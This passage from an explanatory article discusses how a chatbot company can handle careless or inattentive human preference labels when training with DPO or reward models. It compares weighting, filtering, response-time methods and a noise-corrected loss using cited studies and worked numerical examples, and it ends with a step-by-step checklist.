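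| Who gave the 1,000 labels | Keep all equally | Drop the less attentive users | Weight each label by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 from attentive users, 200 coin flips | 640 | 800 | 800 |
| 500 from attentive users, 500 from users with an η of 0.5 | about 560 | 500 | 625 |

Dropping the less attentive users helps in the first case and hurts in the second. When they give half of the labels, dropping them helps only if their η is below about 0.41. Weighting does at least as well in both cases, but it requires the company to know each user's η, and a few votes per person are not enough to estimate it.

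Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in training when they filtered pairs instead of users, keeping only those in which one answer scored clearly higher. This helped consistently when most of the errors were in close comparisons, even if it removed more than half of the data. People who skim but notice large differences would probably make errors of this kind. When the errors were completely random, the filter didn't help, because clear pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled. The strictest filters made the results worse by leaving too little data. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage, since its scores came from the same model that determined the right answers.

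*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes weights for data in which several people judge each pair of responses, but a chatbot company usually has only one judgment per pair. The method estimates how reliable each annotator is, then gives more weight to comparisons on which the reliable annotators agree. It also gives less weight to controversial comparisons, which could reduce the influence of careful people with different tastes.

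### Training on response times

Response times are available even when only one person judges a pair, but it is risky to use them as weights. *Preference Learning with Response Time*, which tested its method on simulated data and preferences between images, treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. It counts a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. In its simplest form, the strength of the preference is then

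$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

Suppose careful users choose A 60% of the time, which makes their average choice 0.2, and take one unit of time. The strength, which is the average choice divided by the average time, is 0.2, corresponding to a 60% chance of choosing A. Now suppose an equal number of skimmers pick A almost instantly because it is longer. The average choice rises to 0.6 and the average time falls to 0.5, so the strength rises to 1.2. That corresponds to a 92% chance of choosing A, compared with 80% from the votes alone. Using response times makes the error worse because the method treats fast answers as evidence of a strong preference.

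*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also relies on the drift-diffusion model. It argues that choices alone are not always enough for a reward model to adapt to a new person's preferences, and that adding response times solves this. The argument depends on fast choices reflecting strong preferences.

*ResponseRank* tried several measures of preference strength on real language data, with four judgments per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. Using agreement between annotators raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, but response times were not a useful signal. This may be because the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which lengthened their times. A chatbot's users click only once, so their times might be more informative, but they also have more reason to rush.

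### Cai and Li's filter

Cai and Li tested whether dropping the users estimated to be least attentive improves a trained model. They simulated 400 users with up to 50 labels each, about 20,000 in total. The users compared answers from a strong and a much weaker version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cai and Li then trained another Qwen model with DPO, once on all the labels and once on only those from the 80% of users their method rated most attentive.

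They tried two populations of users. In the mixed population, 80% of users had an η of 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. In the gradual population, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 0.75. The requests came from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version.

| Requests | Users | Trained on all labels | Trained after filtering |
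|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mixed | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Gradual | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mixed | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Gradual | 67% | 68% |

Filtering also helped when training a Llama model, by between 1 and 8 points. The gains for the mixed population make sense, since the casual users' votes were mostly random. The gains for the gradual population are harder to explain. Even a perfect filter would raise average attentiveness only from 0.75 to about 0.8, and by the calculation above this would not make up for losing a fifth of the labels. The gain was 6 points on one set of requests and 1 point on the other, so chance may have contributed.

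When the same model wrote both answers, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which a real company wouldn't know, raised it to 67%. So the casual users were still doing harm, but the method couldn't identify them without a difference in quality between the models.

No people took part in these experiments. A reward model made the attentive choices and also judged the trained models, while the careless choices were fair coin flips, so Cai and Li never tested the filter on people who skim. Their method can mistake someone who always picks the longer answer for a very attentive user, so filtering real users' choices with it could strengthen a bias towards length.

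### A loss that corrects for random errors

The company can also keep every label and change the formula that DPO minimises. During training, a DPO model implies a probability $p$ that people would prefer the chosen answer. The loss for that label is $-\ln p$, so it is large when the model considers the user's choice unlikely. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this loss for a known rate of random errors, ε:

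$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is what the loss would be if the user had chosen the other answer.

Suppose every careful user prefers the transaction to the lock, but half of all votes are coin flips, so ε is 0.25. The model currently gives the transaction an 80% chance of being preferred.

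| Recorded choice | Share of labels | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | 75% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Lock | 25% | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The average corrected loss is 0.22, the same as ordinary DPO would give if every label were right. Ordinary DPO would lower the model's estimate from 80% towards 75%, because 75% matches the recorded votes. The corrected version keeps raising the estimate, which is correct when every careful user agrees.

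The correction is right only on average. It increases every label's effect on the model, including that of the wrong ones, so the company needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², which equals 1/η².

They tested the method by training GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone, after reversing 40% of the labels at random, which is equivalent to deciding 80% of the votes by coin flip. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. The average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. A similar correction for reward models raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. However, the task was unusually simple, with one clear criterion and no close pairs.

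A company also has to choose a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several and checking the results on data held back from training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, most real annotation has rates of 5–20%, but Gao and colleagues cite rates of 19–37% for crowdworkers. In Copilot Arena, default picks alone may make about a third of the labels wrong.

Methods designed for random errors can do harm when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared several training methods after reversing labels based on answer length, so that shorter answers looked better. One was Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which changes how much each pair counts to cope with reversed labels. Once 20% or more of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The method proposed in *Learning Where It Matters*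 did best, but it also got worse as the errors increased. The experiment doesn't show how the loss from *Provably Robust DPO*, which also assumes random errors, would perform. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for errors that depend on the particular pair, which seem closer to the errors people make when they skim.

### Whose preferences a filter removes

A filter that improves the average label can still make the data less representative. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015) report in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* that 30–40% of people failed hidden-instruction checks in online surveys, depending on the question. Women and older people were more likely to pay attention, and Black respondents were less likely to, so dropping everyone who fails changes whose opinions the survey measures. Berinsky and colleagues recommend reporting results for both attentive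 and inattentive respondents.

Keeping every respondent can also distort the results. In a doctoral thesis, Li (2022) reports that ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of people's political attitudes and behaviour.

A chatbot company could underrepresent phone users in the same way. Suppose 700 of 1,000 labels come from computers and 300 from phones, and a minimum reading time removes 20% of the computer labels and 60% of the phone labels. The phone users' share falls from 30% to about 18%. If they prefer shorter answers because their screens are small, the trained chatbot will write longer answers than it would have without the filter. The company can restore the balance by counting each remaining phone label twice, but this assumes that phone users who read slowly have the same preferences as those who don't.

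A time limit can also remove experts, whose quick labels may be worth more than a beginner's careful ones.

Filters based on agreement disproportionately exclude people with unusual tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers have to decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. It finds that developers make decisions like this in very different ways and often don't fully explain them. If 10% of users want brief answers and the filter removes most of those users as unreliable, the company will have little evidence that anyone wants brief answers.

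A survey researcher can publish results with and without the low-effort answers, but a company usually releases one model to everyone. It can still train one version on all the labels and another on only those that pass the filter, then check which kinds of users and requests the second version serves worse.

### Choosing a remedy

The company should look for systematic errors first, because the remedies for random errors can make them worse.

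1. **Get some careful labels.** Pay people to read about 1,000 randomly selected pairs properly, and don't train on these pairs.
2. **Check the placement.** If one model's answers appeared more often in the favoured position, keep equal numbers of comparisons with that model in each position. If its answers always appeared there, don't train on the labels.
3. **Look for skimming.** If users chose the longer answer clearly more often than the careful readers did on the same pairs, don't filter by estimated attentiveness or use a loss that assumes random errors. Train on pairs of similar length, and pay for careful labels where the lengths differ a lot.
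4. **Estimate the random errors.** If η is above about 0.4, fewer than 30% of the labels are wrong. Keep them all and try the corrected loss.
5. **If η is lower, find the source.** Drop very fast votes if they split evenly between a strong model and a weak one. Drop or down-weight individual users only if they have cast dozens of votes. If neither group stands out, collect more labels or don't train on them.
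6. **Check who is left.** Compare the mix of devices, languages and subjects before and after filtering, and give more weight to groups that lost many labels.
7. **Test the remedy.** Train one reward model with it and one without, and see which agrees more often with the careful readers. With DPO, ask careful readers to compare the two trained chatbots' answers. If the difference is within the margin of error, keep the simpler method.
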